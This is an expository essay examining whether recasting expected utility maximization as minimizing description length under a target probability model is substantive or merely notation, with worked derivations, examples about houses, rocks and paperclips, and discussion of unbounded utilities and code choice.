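# Is recasting utility maximization as compression substantive or merely a change of variables?

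## What does it mean to call optimization compression?

Expected utility maximization is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns a number to each possible outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Compression, a concept from information theory, means describing something in as few symbols as possible. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) argued that the two are the same activity. He pointed out that every utility function has a matching probability model, and that an agent who maximizes the utility also minimizes the average number of bits needed to describe the world in a code built for that model. For a finite set of outcomes, the algebra is short and correct, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether it teaches us anything about agents or goals.

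### What preferences fix, and what they leave open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats expected utility theory as the orthodox theory of how an agent ought to choose, and presents such theories as a minimal account of rationality. They concern how an agent's preferences and other attitudes should cohere, not whether the agent wants the right things or has reasonable beliefs.

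In an example from *Utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, no ice cream has a utility of 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. A coin flip between chocolate and nothing has an expected utility of 4, so the agent prefers vanilla for certain. A gamble with a 70% chance of chocolate and a 30% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 5.6, so the agent prefers it to vanilla.

Doubling all three utilities gives the options scores of 8, 10 and 11.2, and the agent chooses as before. Adding 5 to every utility instead gives 9, 10 and 10.6, and the choice is again the same. Both changes keep the step from vanilla to chocolate 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla. Squaring the utilities keeps the flavors in order (0, 25, 64) but changes that ratio, and the coin flip now scores 32 and beats the sure vanilla. So preferences over gambles fix a utility function only up to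 a positive scale factor and an added constant.

Utility therefore has no natural zero or unit, so a difference of five units means nothing until it is compared with another difference. The freedom to rescale and shift utilities also lets us turn them into probabilities. Arbitrary utilities need not be nonnegative and add up to one, as probabilities must, but we can always rescale and shift them so that their exponentials do.

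### Codes, and the price of using the wrong one

Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot and the rare letter Q four symbols. Efficient codes all use short descriptions for frequent events and long ones for rare events. Suppose a building lot can be in four states, and a probability model assigns them the probabilities in the table.

| State of the lot | Probability under the model | Codeword | Length in bits |
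|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bare frame | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Stacked lumber | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Scattered lumber | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a long string of them without separators. Each codeword's length in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of its outcome's probability, so halving the probability adds one bit. The probabilities here are powers of two, which makes the lengths whole numbers. Other probabilities give fractional lengths, but encoding many outcomes together can bring the average length per outcome as close as desired to the fractional average.

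If the lot really does behave as the model has it, the average description takes ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. This is the entropy of the distribution, the average code length of its outcomes under its own best code. In symbols, for a distribution P over states x,

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

Suppose instead that all four states are equally likely and the coder keeps using the same codewords. The average is now (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. This average is a cross-entropy, −Σ P(x) log₂ M(x), where P is the distribution the outcomes come from and M is the distribution the code was designed for. A code designed for four equally likely states would need only 2 bits. The extra 0.25 bit is the penalty for the mismatch, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖M). Cover and Thomas (2006), in the standard textbook *Elements of Information Theory*, state the general rule that describing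 outcomes of P with a code for M takes H(P) + D(P‖M) bits on average. They also prove that the penalty is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

KL divergence, though often called a distance, depends on which distribution generates the outcomes and which supplies the code. In the example above, swapping the two distributions happens to give 0.25 bit again. But suppose a lot is certain to contain a finished house. Describing it with the code in the table takes 1 bit and its entropy is 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. In the other direction, a code designed for lots that always contain a finished house has no codeword for a bare frame, so the divergence is infinite. Cover and Thomas give a milder example, in which the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four is 0.2075 bit in one direction and 0.1887 in the other.

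### Building a house

Before Wentworth, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alex Flint described optimization as pushing the world into a small set of states from any of a large number of starting points. Flint's example was building a house. The builders may start with the lumber arranged in many different ways, and if someone moves the whole pile ten feet to the left halfway through the job, they still end up with a house. Wentworth adds a code to this example. Suppose a probability model assigns high probability to there being a house on the lot. An efficient code for that model uses few bits for world-states with a house and many for world-states with loose lumber. Turning the lumber into a house therefore moves the world from a state with a long description to one with a short description.

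Here is an example with made-up numbers for the table's four states. If nobody builds, the lot contains stacked or scattered lumber with equal probability, and the house code uses 3 bits for either one. If the builders work, they have a three-in-four chance of finishing the house and a one-in-four chance of finishing only the frame, so the average code length falls by 1.75 bits, to 1.25. We can also describe the same builders with a utility function that assigns 2 to the house, 1 to the frame, and 0 to lumber in any condition. Their work then raises expected utility from 0 to 1.75. The two changes match by construction, because every code length in the table is 3 minus the utility.

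In ordinary compression, the data are fixed and the coder looks for a code that suits them. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, which sets out a method of statistical inference built on this kind of compression, equates learning with finding regularity. The more regular the data are, the fewer symbols are needed to describe them. The builders instead keep the code fixed and change the world to suit it. Nobody has to write down a codeword or believe the model. Wentworth stresses that he uses a "wrong" model on purpose, as a stand-in for a goal, so a lot full of lumber is not evidence against it.

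A compressed state can also be complicated in the everyday sense. A house with plumbing and wiring may well be more intricate than a heap of boards, but it gets the shorter description if someone wants a house. A demolition crew has the opposite goal, so its code might assign 1 bit to scattered lumber, 2 to stacked lumber, and 3 each to the frame and the house. Under that code, the builders' work raises the average from 1.5 bits to 3, even though the same work compresses the world under the builders' own code.

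A real lot has far more than the example's four states, because every arrangement of the boards counts as a separate state. A model can therefore put 90% on "there is a house" and still give each house a long code. Suppose it spreads the 90% evenly over a million different houses and puts the other 10% on one particular pile of lumber. Each house then gets a code of about 20 bits, while the pile gets one of about 3.3 bits. Wentworth's informal version leaves this out, but the omission doesn't affect his example, since lumber can lie around in vastly more ways than it can form a house. The exact version of the proposal avoids the problem by building the target model state by state, so that a state with higher utility always gets a higher probability and a shorter code.

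### A logarithm, or a foundation?

On the deflationary view, the recasting is only a change of variables. The target model is built by exponentiating the utility function, and code length is the negative logarithm of the probability that model assigns, so code length equals negative utility plus a constant. Ranking actions from fewest to most expected bits therefore gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected utility. Wentworth himself tells readers of the house example that if it seems "kind of trivial and obvious", they have probably understood it.

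Wentworth makes the translation because of what it might lead to. He thinks it gives utility functions a built-in meaning, beyond recording which things an agent prefers to which. He also considers the usual arguments for expected utility much less solid than the information-theoretic arguments for probability, which have had no place for goals. The usual arguments include coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose choices break certain rules will give up some resource, typically money, for nothing. If a goal is a kind of code, there may be coherence theorems that use only information theory. Wentworth imagines negentropy (roughly, how far a system falls short of maximum disorder) replacing money in these theorems, and he hopes the result would suit embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on.

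That would be a substantial result to get from taking a logarithm, but the 2021 post contains no such theorem. Wentworth is open about this. He "imagines" that the theorems exist and says the formulation "smells like" a foundation. The deflationary view is supported by a proof of equivalence, while the case for substance rests on a research program, which we can judge only by what it has produced or could produce.

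### When is a reformulation more than new notation?

Philosophers of science face this problem with physical theories, which often come in several equivalent versions. In *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, Hunt (2020) proposed that a reformulation matters if it changes what someone needs to know, or what it is enough to know, to present an explanation. Writing V for the numeral 5 throughout arithmetic changes only the notation, and switching from right-handed to left-handed coordinates is just as trivial. Hunt admits that the border between trivial and nontrivial reformulations is hard to draw precisely, and he relies on clear cases.

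His main case is classical mechanics. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's version describes a system by its positions and velocities, and William Rowan Hamilton's by its positions and momenta. For a system with n degrees of freedom, the Lagrangian version has n second-order differential equations and the Hamiltonian version has 2n first-order ones. Over a wide class of systems the two carry the same physical information. Yet they can differ in how much work is left to do. Think of a planet moving around a star. The force doesn't depend on the planet's angle, so its angular momentum is constant. Its angular velocity isn't constant: the planet speeds up when it comes close. In the Lagrangian version the angular velocity stays in the problem as a live variable. In the Hamiltonian version the constant momentum takes its place, the angle has already dropped out, and what remains is a problem about distance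 alone. (Substituting the constant straight into the Lagrangian seems like an obvious shortcut, but it gives an equation of motion with a wrong sign.)

Calling a reformulation "merely a change of variables" is not a complete objection to it, because some changes of variables make hard problems easier. The step from Lagrangian to Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, replaces velocities with momenta.

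On its face, though, translating utility into bits looks more like a change of notation, such as writing V for 5. Computing an expected code length requires the probability and utility of every outcome, just as computing expected utility does, plus a normalizing constant that doesn't affect any choice. If the recasting has substance, it has to come from what people can do with entropies and divergences, and there are four questions to ask about it.

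1. Does it rule anything out? A description that fits every possible pattern of behavior gives no guidance about which pattern to expect. An exact equivalence can't forbid what the original theory allows, and Hamiltonian mechanics is no stricter than Lagrangian mechanics where the two coincide. So a "no" here is compatible with great usefulness. It does count against anyone who offers the recasting as a discovery about how agents behave.

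2. Does it yield a quantity that the old form lacked? Utility has no unit and bits do. If bits measured how much an agent had optimized its surroundings, one could compare a house builder with a chess player, which their utility functions alone don't permit. The obvious worry is that the free scale factor in the utility function reappears in the bits.

3. Does it make theorems or computations available? This is close to Hunt's criterion, and the planet is an example of passing it. Information theory has a large stock of results about entropy, coding and communication. A result from that stock would have to settle something about choice that was hard to prove, or hard to see, in the language of utility. Retelling a known fact in bits wouldn't do.

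4. Does it suggest generalizations that come apart from the original? Two formulations can agree on a shared domain and part ways outside it. Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala (2023), in *Hamiltonian Privilege*, argue that this is true of mechanics, at least for systems that conserve energy. A Lagrangian system has to meet an extra condition, namely that its path through physical space determines its momentum. A photon, treated as a classical particle, breaks the condition, because all photons travel at the same speed and two with different momenta can follow the same path. Bradley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*, likewise notes that the existing proof of equivalence covers only "hyperregular" models, in which velocities and momenta determine one another, and so leaves out gauge theories, whose equations contain redundant variables.

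The question about generalizations is probably the easiest to satisfy trivially, since any formula can inspire a different one. Hunt and colleagues guard against this by requiring that the more general framework still be wholly about classical mechanics. Otherwise, one could make any theory "more general" by adding arbitrary alternatives. The same caution applies to recasting utility maximization as compression. An extension that starts from code lengths and recommends different choices from expected utility may be a good theory, but it is a new theory with its own assumptions, and it needs arguments beyond the original equivalence.

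## How does a utility function become a probability model?

Preferences over gambles don't determine a utility function's scale or zero point, and translating utility into bits partly fixes them. Suppose there is a finite set of world states, and each state x has utility u(x). Each action a has an outcome distribution P_a, where P_a(x) is the probability of ending up in x. We want a target model M2 such that, for any two actions, the one with higher expected utility has outcomes with a shorter average code length under M2.

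### The derivation

Multiply the utility by a positive number α, add a constant β, and let the result be the logarithm of a probability:

αu(x) + β = log₂ M2(x).

Raising 2 to the power of each side gives the probability itself:

M2(x) = 2^(αu(x) + β).

These numbers are positive whatever α and β are, so we only have to make them add up to one. That requires

β = −log₂ Σ 2^(αu(x)),

where the sum runs over all the states. This settles β, but any positive α will do, so each utility function has a whole family of target models.

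An efficient code for M2 uses −log₂ M2(x) bits for state x. If the agent takes action a, the average code length is the cross-entropy

L(a) = −Σ P_a(x) log₂ M2(x) = −α Σ P_a(x) u(x) − β.

The β comes out of the sum intact because the probabilities in P_a add up to one. What remains inside the sum is the action's expected utility, EU(a). When we compare two actions, β cancels:

L(a) − L(b) = −α [EU(a) − EU(b)].

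Since α is positive, the action with the higher expected utility has the shorter average code length, and actions with equal expected utility have equal average code lengths. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* gives the same derivation with powers of e instead of powers of 2, which changes only the unit of code length.

The cancellation depends on β being the same for every action, so the sum that defines β has to include all the states, even those a particular action can't reach. If each action had its own model, built only from the states it can reach, then the outcome of an action that leads to only one state would take 0 bits to encode, however good or bad that state was.

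Any model M2 that assigns every state a positive probability also defines a utility function, u(x) = log₂ M2(x). Minimizing average code length under M2 is then the same as maximizing the expectation of u. A model that makes all states equally likely corresponds to an agent who doesn't care what happens. A model that gives some state zero probability has no counterpart among ordinary utility functions, because that state would need a utility of minus infinity, and the agent would refuse any risk of it, however small.

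The identity also holds for agents that collect rewards over many time steps. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) proves that, for any positive scale factor, the expected total reward equals a constant minus the summed cross-entropies divided by that factor. The reward function may change from step to step. Each step then has its own target model and normalizing constant, but the constants don't depend on what the agent does.

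### Three states, worked through

Let the utilities be 0, 1 and 2, and let one unit of utility be worth one bit, so α = 1. Raising 2 to each utility gives 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7.

| State | Utility | Power of 2 | Target probability | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | 2.81 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| Best | 2 | 4 | 4/7 | 0.81 |

An action that leads to the middle state for certain has an expected utility of 1 and an expected code length of 1.81 bits. A coin flip between the worst and best states also has an expected utility of 1, and its expected code length is (2.81 + 0.81)/2 = 1.81 bits. If the chance of the best state rises to 70%, expected utility rises to 1.4 and expected code length falls to 1.41 bits. In each case, the expected code length is 2.81 minus the expected utility.

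The order of the two distributions matters in cross-entropy, as it does in KL divergence. If the outcomes came from the target model and the code came from the action, the cross-entropy would be infinite for an action that guaranteed the best state, so an agent minimizing it would avoid the best action available.

Dividing each utility by their total also produces probabilities, but it can change the agent's preferences between gambles. Adding 1 to the utilities in the table, which leaves the preferences unchanged, makes them 1, 2 and 3, and dividing by 6 gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The states are still in the right order, but their code lengths are 2.58, 1.58 and 1 bit. A coin flip between the worst and best states therefore has an expected code length of 1.79 bits, compared with 1.58 for the sure middle state. The agent was indifferent between these two options, but minimizing expected code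 length would mean choosing the middle state.

Only the exponential form avoids such errors. If average code length ranks every gamble the way expected utility does, then log₂ M2 is a utility function for the same preferences. Any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, so log₂ M2 must equal a positive multiple of the original utility function plus a constant, which is the equation the derivation started from.

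### What the translation preserves

The conversion multiplies differences in expected utility between actions by α, which preserves the ratios between those differences. If switching from a to b gains three times as much utility as switching from c to d, it also saves three times as many bits. The code length of a single state or action carries no information about preferences by itself.

The house-building code from the previous section shows why. It comes from the same recipe with α = 1 and the same utilities, except that two states have a utility of 0. The powers of 2 therefore add up to 8 instead of 7, so the house costs exactly 1 bit while the best state in the three-state example costs 0.81. The only change is that the list distinguishes stacked lumber from scattered lumber. Nobody wants a house any less for that, and the gap between house and frame is still 1 bit. Dividing the worst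 state more finely would lengthen every code by the same amount and leave all the gaps alone. (Changing α would stretch or shrink the gaps, again without changing any choice.)

### An earlier version, and an argument for the logarithm

Ortega and Braun published the same construction twelve years before Wentworth's post, as Theorem 2 of *A conversion between utility and information* (2009). They take a number for how desirable each outcome is, multiply it by any positive α, and add the β from the derivation above, using natural logarithms. The results are the log probabilities of a distribution that ranks the outcomes in the same order.

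For Ortega and Braun, this followed a more ambitious result, their Theorem 1, which starts with a probability distribution and determines what form a "reward" for events can take under three requirements. Rewards must be real numbers. They must be additive, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given that one already has coffee. A more probable event must have a higher reward than a less probable one, even when the two probabilities are conditional on different things. The reward of x given y must then be k log Pr(x|y), where k is a positive constant that sets the unit.

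The proof is a squeeze argument, which a small example illustrates. Three independent events with probability 1/10 have a joint probability of 1/1000, and by additivity their joint reward is three times the reward of one. Nine heads in a row have probability 1/512, and ten have 1/1024. Since 1/1000 lies between these, the tripled reward must, by the ordering requirement, lie between nine and ten times the reward of a single heads. Dividing by three, the reward of a one-in-ten event is between 3 and 3.33 times that of heads. With ten such events, the range narrows to between 3.3 and 3.4. As the number of events grows, the bounds converge to log 10 / log 2, or about 3.32.

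If we read these rewards as utilities, they are odd in that a broad event always has at least as high a reward as any narrower event inside it. In the three-state example, the event "best or worst" has probability 5/7 and a reward of −0.49 bits, whereas "best" alone has a reward of −0.81 bits. Ending up in either the best or the worst state therefore counts as better than ending up in the best. Decision theorists who assign values to events normally value "A or B" at a probability-weighted average of its parts, which can't exceed the value of the better part.

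The equivalence still holds, because it needs rewards only for single, fully specified states. But this does limit what Theorem 1 can contribute, because the theorem explains why a quantity that is additive and ordered like probability has to be a logarithm, and utilities of events in the usual sense aren't such a quantity. For Wentworth's purposes, the logarithm already follows from the uniqueness of utility functions, without requiring anyone to believe that probable things are desirable.

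### Is the more probable the more desirable?

That belief needs some defending, and Ortega and Braun changed its scope over three papers. In 2009 they took the position of an outside observer, who sees that some histories of a system are more probable than others and might say this is because they are more desirable to the system. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, called this a "teleological" interpretation and applied it to stochastic systems in general, which, read literally, would mean that a die loaded to land on six prefers sixes.

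*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) proposes a more careful version. This version covers events that a decision-maker can choose between, and it assumes that the decision-maker can freely pick their probabilities. The paper introduces the resulting equation with the words "If one is willing to accept Definition 1". It also adds an adversary, for whom the more probable event is the less desirable one. This helps model hostile environments, but it also means that probabilities reveal what is desirable only to someone who already knows whether the choices come from a friend or an opponent.

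Even for free choices, the premise fits only a particular kind of chooser. An expected-utility maximizer who could select any of the three states would select the best one every time. The choice frequencies would be 0, 0 and 1, so we could not infer from them how the other two states compare. A chooser whose frequencies matched the target model would select the best state only four times in seven, for an average utility of 1.43 instead of 2. Ortega and Braun intend their theory for decision-makers with limited resources, who act somewhat randomly, and they recover the perfect maximizer as a limiting case. The premise is an experimentally testable hypothesis about such noisy choices.

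The free energy principle in neuroscience holds that the brain works to minimize surprise. Many researchers who apply it to action make a similar assumption, that an outcome's utility equals the logarithm of its prior probability. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, questions this assumption. Someone born into poverty may be very likely to lack basic goods, but that doesn't make lacking them good. The defense, as Gershman reconstructs it, is that evolution has equipped us to believe that bad states are improbable, because ancestors who spent much time in them were less likely to reproduce. He leaves open whether this is reasonable. He concludes that the approach is a "notational variant" of Bayesian decision theory when utilities and probabilities are stipulated to be equivalent, but that it can make distinctive predictions when they differ.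 It could also do so if it led to different approximations or a different implementation in the brain.

Much of the trouble comes from using one word for two distributions. The poverty example concerns a forecast, which corresponds to the outcome distribution P, while the target model M2 represents a goal. Wentworth added in the comments on his post that neither distribution has to be the optimizer's own model of the world. The notation of active inference, the branch of the free energy approach that deals with action, makes goals and forecasts easy to confuse. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that the symbol for the probability of an observation stands for both the agent's preferences and the probability under its model, although the two usually differ. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes the preferences as a separate desired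 distribution over future outcomes, and traces several problems to how active inference tries to reconcile what the agent desires with what it can realize.

So the premise is true of M2 by construction. This doesn't imply that good things are likely to happen, or that the agent expects them to. Extending the premise to forecasts or beliefs requires evidence that the equivalence doesn't provide.

### Utilities without a ceiling

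The derivation assumed finitely many states. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, asked what happens without that assumption. Typical utility functions, such as pleasure minus pain or the number of paperclips, have no upper or lower limit, but code lengths cannot fall below 0 bits. Every probability model therefore has at least one state with the shortest code, which would have to be the best possible state. A classical utilitarian thinks every state of the world has a better alternative, so no state can be the best.

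Rohin Shah, another commenter, replied that higher possible utilities require a bigger world, which takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimized it. If at most 10 paperclips are possible, the unoptimized world might take 100 bits and the optimized one 1 bit. If 10^100 are possible, the unoptimized world might take 10^101 bits and the optimized one still 1. There is always enough room to improve because the description of the unoptimized world gets longer as the maximum utility rises. This works for any finite maximum, however large. But a finite maximum implies a best state, which Kokotajlo's utilitarian doesn't have, so that utilitarian still has no target model.

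Wentworth located the problem in the normalizing sum of powers, which can be infinite. If it is, no β makes the probabilities add up to one. This can happen even when utilities aren't large. For example, if every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, the sum adds the same positive number infinitely many times. Very negative utilities cause no trouble, since they turn into probabilities close to zero.

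That example also exposes a gap in Ortega and Braun's Theorem 2. They assume a countable set of outcomes and utilities with an upper limit. The constant utility satisfies these assumptions, but their proof divides by a sum that may be infinite, so the theorem must also require the sum to be finite. Their 2010 paper avoids the problem by assuming finite probability spaces throughout. The sum can be finite even with infinitely many outcomes. If someone loses one unit of utility for each paperclip, the powers of two are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2, and the code for n paperclips takes n + 1 bits. In borderline cases, whether the sum is finite depends on the scale factor α. If n paperclips have a utility of −log₂ n, counting from n = 1, the sum is infinite for α = 1 and about 1.64 for α = 2.

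Even a utility function with an upper limit may have no target model. Suppose n paperclips have a utility of 1 − 1/2^n, which rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1. A target model would have to give each number of paperclips a higher probability than the one before, and infinitely many rising probabilities can't add up to one. In general, a target model can exist only if each state has finitely many others that are at least as good. Sonata Green reached a similar conclusion in the comments by counting codewords. Suppose someone wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, and the codeword for a blank wall has 20 symbols. Each additional hole has to shorten the codeword by at least one symbol, so no shorter codewords are left after 20 holes. Green's argument assumes codewords of whole-number length, but allowing fractional lengths doesn't help, because the probabilities still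 have to rise forever.

### Is it still a description length?

Wentworth's answer was to leave the target model unnormalized and treat it as the limit of a series of ordinary ones. Give each paperclip one unit of utility, worth one bit, and allow only counts below some cap n. The powers of 2 then add up to 2^n − 1, so a world with X paperclips has a code length of

log₂(2^n − 1) − X,

which is very close to n − X. With a cap of 10, three paperclips cost about 7 bits and five cost about 5. With a cap of 1,000, the costs are about 997 and 995. As the cap rises, the cost of any particular number of paperclips grows without limit, while the difference between three and five remains exactly 2 bits. Wentworth takes the growing term, which is the same for every X, as a reference point and drops it. What remains is −X, the number of bits relative to that reference.

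This restores the ranking of actions. The difference between two actions' relative lengths is still −α times the difference between their expected utilities, provided those expected utilities exist, which they may not. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent that interacts repeatedly with its environment and whose hypotheses about that environment include all computable functions. Under his assumptions, one of which he calls possibly "not-so-plausible", an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. Part of Kokotajlo's objection is therefore a problem for expected utility theory with or without the translation. But the translation also fails in some cases where expected utilities are well defined. For example, an agent choosing between three paperclips for sure and a coin flip between one and seven can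 compute expected utilities of 3 and 4, even though its utility function has no upper bound and no normalized target model exists.

Wentworth compares the procedure to two accepted practices. Bayesian statisticians sometimes use "improper" distributions, which don't add up to one, and information theorists drop an infinite term for continuous quantities, because specifying a real number exactly would take infinitely many bits. Neither precedent fits perfectly. Statisticians mostly use improper distributions as starting points and rely on data to produce a proper one, but this procedure has no such later step. A continuous quantity has a proper probability density, and rounding it to any chosen precision gives real codewords. The capped paperclip models also have real codewords, but they don't approach any distribution as the cap rises, because the probability of each particular number of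 paperclips shrinks toward zero and nearly all of the probability sits just below the cap, however high the cap is.

With finitely many states, "description length" has its ordinary meaning. In the three-state example, the codewords 110, 10 and 0 round each length up to a whole number and preserve the one-bit gaps. The term also keeps its ordinary meaning for paperclips if their number is capped. Without a cap, five paperclips have a relative length of −5 bits, and no codeword has a negative length. No code can give five paperclips a finite length and always give more paperclips a shorter one. The relative length is just the utility with its sign reversed, measured in units of α, so the deflationary view is right in this case. Results from information theory that require a normalized model also no longer apply automatically. For example, the penalty for using the wrong code can't be negative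 for a real code, but here it is −5 bits for a world that is certain to contain five paperclips.

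## Does the framing rule anything out?

Critics object that the recasting fits any system at all. Their argument has four steps.

1. With finitely many states, every utility function has a target model.
2. Whatever a system does, we can pick a code that gives its actual effects the shortest descriptions.
3. So every system compresses the world under some code.
4. So calling a system a compressor says nothing about it.

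A rock rolls from the summit of a hill to the foot. We divide the hillside into four places and choose a code that uses 1 bit for the foot, 2 for the lower slope, and 3 each for the upper slope and the summit. The rock's descent then shortens the description of its position by 2 bits, the same reduction a crew achieves under the house code by turning stacked lumber into a finished house.

The same argument already existed for utility functions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Rohin Shah's version: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which has the goal of doing so, and a rock, which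 might have the goal of rolling down a hill or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also point out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. In bits, that reward corresponds to a code that assigns 2 bits to each of the four places, so the rock minimizes code length wherever it goes.

The argument also needs a small correction. Under that last code, the rock minimizes the description length but doesn't shorten it, because the code gives every place a description of the same length. A rock that never moves can't shorten a description under any code. To say that a system compresses the world, we have to compare the description length with what it was beforehand or with what it would have been without the system.

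If a system changes the probability of any state, at least one state becomes more probable, because the probabilities add up to one before and after. If that state has a utility of 1 and every other state has a utility of 0, the average code length falls by α times the increase in probability. If no probability changes, no code gives a shorter average. So a system compresses the world under some code exactly when it changes the probability of some state.

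Even a wind that only scatters things counts as a compressor. Suppose a leaf is certain to be in one spot, and after a gust it is equally likely to be there or in any of three others. If the original spot has utility 0, each of the others has utility 1, and α = 1, the average code length falls from 2.81 bits to 2.06. The critics' conclusion is therefore nearly right. If we call something a compressor without naming the code, we are saying only that it had an effect.

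### Choosing the code before or after

Now suppose a sculptor wants the rock to stay on the summit. Her utilities are 2 for the summit, 1 for the upper slope and 0 for the two lower places, so with α = 1 her code lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. When the rock rolls to the foot, its description grows from 1 bit to 3. We learn something about the rock from that statement, because it would have been false if the rock had stayed where it was. But the sculptor could have conveyed the same information by saying that she had lost two units of utility. Translating a goal that is already fixed into code lengths is harmless, but it adds nothing.

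If nobody has stated a goal, we can watch a rock roll to the foot of a hill and then choose a code that gives the foot a 1-bit codeword. If the rock had stopped on the lower slope, we would have given the lower slope that codeword instead. No resting place could have counted against the claim that the rock compresses the hillside, so the claim is empty. A utility function written down after the event would be just as empty, so translating it into bits doesn't help.

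In ordinary communication, a sender and a receiver have to agree on a code before they communicate, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) describe in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. A sender who chose the code after seeing the message could give any message a one-bit codeword, but the receiver couldn't decode it. Wentworth's use of codes involves no sender or receiver, so choosing the code afterwards causes no visible failure. Anyone who wants the code fixed in advance has to add that as a separate rule.

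### Do usable codes mostly agree?

Wentworth returned to the objection in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a LessWrong post. He thought that people who say any system can be modeled as a utility maximizer have usually misunderstood what coherence theorems are about. A commenter, keith_wynroe, applied the objection to the 2021 equivalence (his comments also appear in *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*). For any system, one can choose a coding scheme that gives the shortest descriptions to the system's long-term effects on some distant region of space and time, so the description length goes down by construction. keith_wynroe concluded that it makes no sense to call a system an optimizer intrinsically, because "everything is an optimizer relative to some encoding scheme".

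Abel and colleagues defend a similar view of agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, which must include a principle for deciding when a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system. For codes, at least, this objection is too strong. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the observer doesn't decide how fast the car is moving relative to the road. Likewise, the observer doesn't decide whether the rock shortens descriptions under the sculptor's code. We still lack a reason to prefer one code to another.

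Another commenter, dxu, offered one. dxu wrote that all encoding schemes "differ from each other by at most a finite prefix". The prefix can in principle be any length, but a scheme has to run on some physical system, and dxu argued that no physical system could implement a scheme with an astronomically long prefix. Virtually all the remaining schemes would then sort goals into natural and unnatural in the same way. If so, keith_wynroe's freedom to choose an encoding would be mostly an illusion.

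This reply rests on a mathematical result about shortest programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The choice of programming language changes K(x) only by a limited amount. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate this with LISP and Java. Someone can write a LISP program that translates Java into LISP, so the shortest LISP program for a string exceeds the shortest Java program by at most an allowance for the translator, and the same holds in the other direction. This allowance, which is dxu's prefix, is the same for every string. In either language, a million zeros have a short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly don't.

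This works because both languages are universal, meaning they can express any computation. A target model's code needn't be universal. It is just a list of lengths, which can follow any preferences. The sculptor's code gives the summit 1 bit and the foot 3, while the code we wrote for the rock reverses these lengths, and neither code contains a translator for the other. Because there are only four places, the two codes differ by at most a constant, 2 bits. This is also the largest gap between any two places in either code, so two codes within that bound can still represent opposite goals.

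*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) draws the same contrast. Unlike a code built for one distribution, a code based on shortest programs is nearly optimal in the long run for every distribution that a program can compute. It is this versatile because its only bias is toward simplicity, which also makes it useless for representing most goals. If we used it as the target model, the builders and the demolition crew would have the same goal, and an empty lot would probably get a shorter description than a house.

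So the finite-prefix result applies to the length of the target model itself, not to the description lengths that model assigns to states of the world. In a longer explanation, dxu compares descriptions of optimization criteria, not of the states they favor. The reply therefore works only if we count the bits needed to specify M2 as well as the bits needed to describe the world using it.

### What it costs to specify the goal

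*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) connects the two lengths in one line. For any computable distribution M,

K(x) ≤ −log₂ M(x) + K(M) + c,

where K(M) is the length of the shortest program that computes M, and c is a constant that depends on neither x nor M. The reason is that we can always describe x by giving the recipe for M followed by x's codeword under M. This description can't be shorter than the shortest one. So if x is complicated and M gives it a short codeword, M has to be complicated too.

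Grünwald and Vitányi discuss an extreme case, a distribution that puts all its probability on one n-bit string whose complexity is greater than n. The entropy is zero because the outcome is certain, yet the shortest program for the string is more than n bits long. The distribution itself contains the missing information. Anyone who has it can recover the string by checking n-bit strings until they find the one with probability 1, so the distribution must be at least about as complex as the string.

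Under the same accounting, choosing a code after the event doesn't shorten the total description unless the outcome has a special pattern. Suppose the hillside has 2^20 numbered spots, about a million. A code that treats them alike uses 20 bits for each spot. After a rock stops at spot 613,208, we could write a model that puts half its probability there, which reduces the description of the outcome to 1 bit. But if the number has no special pattern, the model needs about 20 bits to name the spot, so the total is no shorter than before.

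If a thousand rocks all stop at spot 613,208, the even code uses 20,000 bits and the new one uses 1,000, plus the same 20 or so to name the spot. The new code now saves far more bits than it takes to name the spot, even though we still wrote it after watching. So a code chosen after the event can be informative if it is short compared with the behavior it covers. This test is better than forbidding such codes, since we usually learn about goals from behavior.

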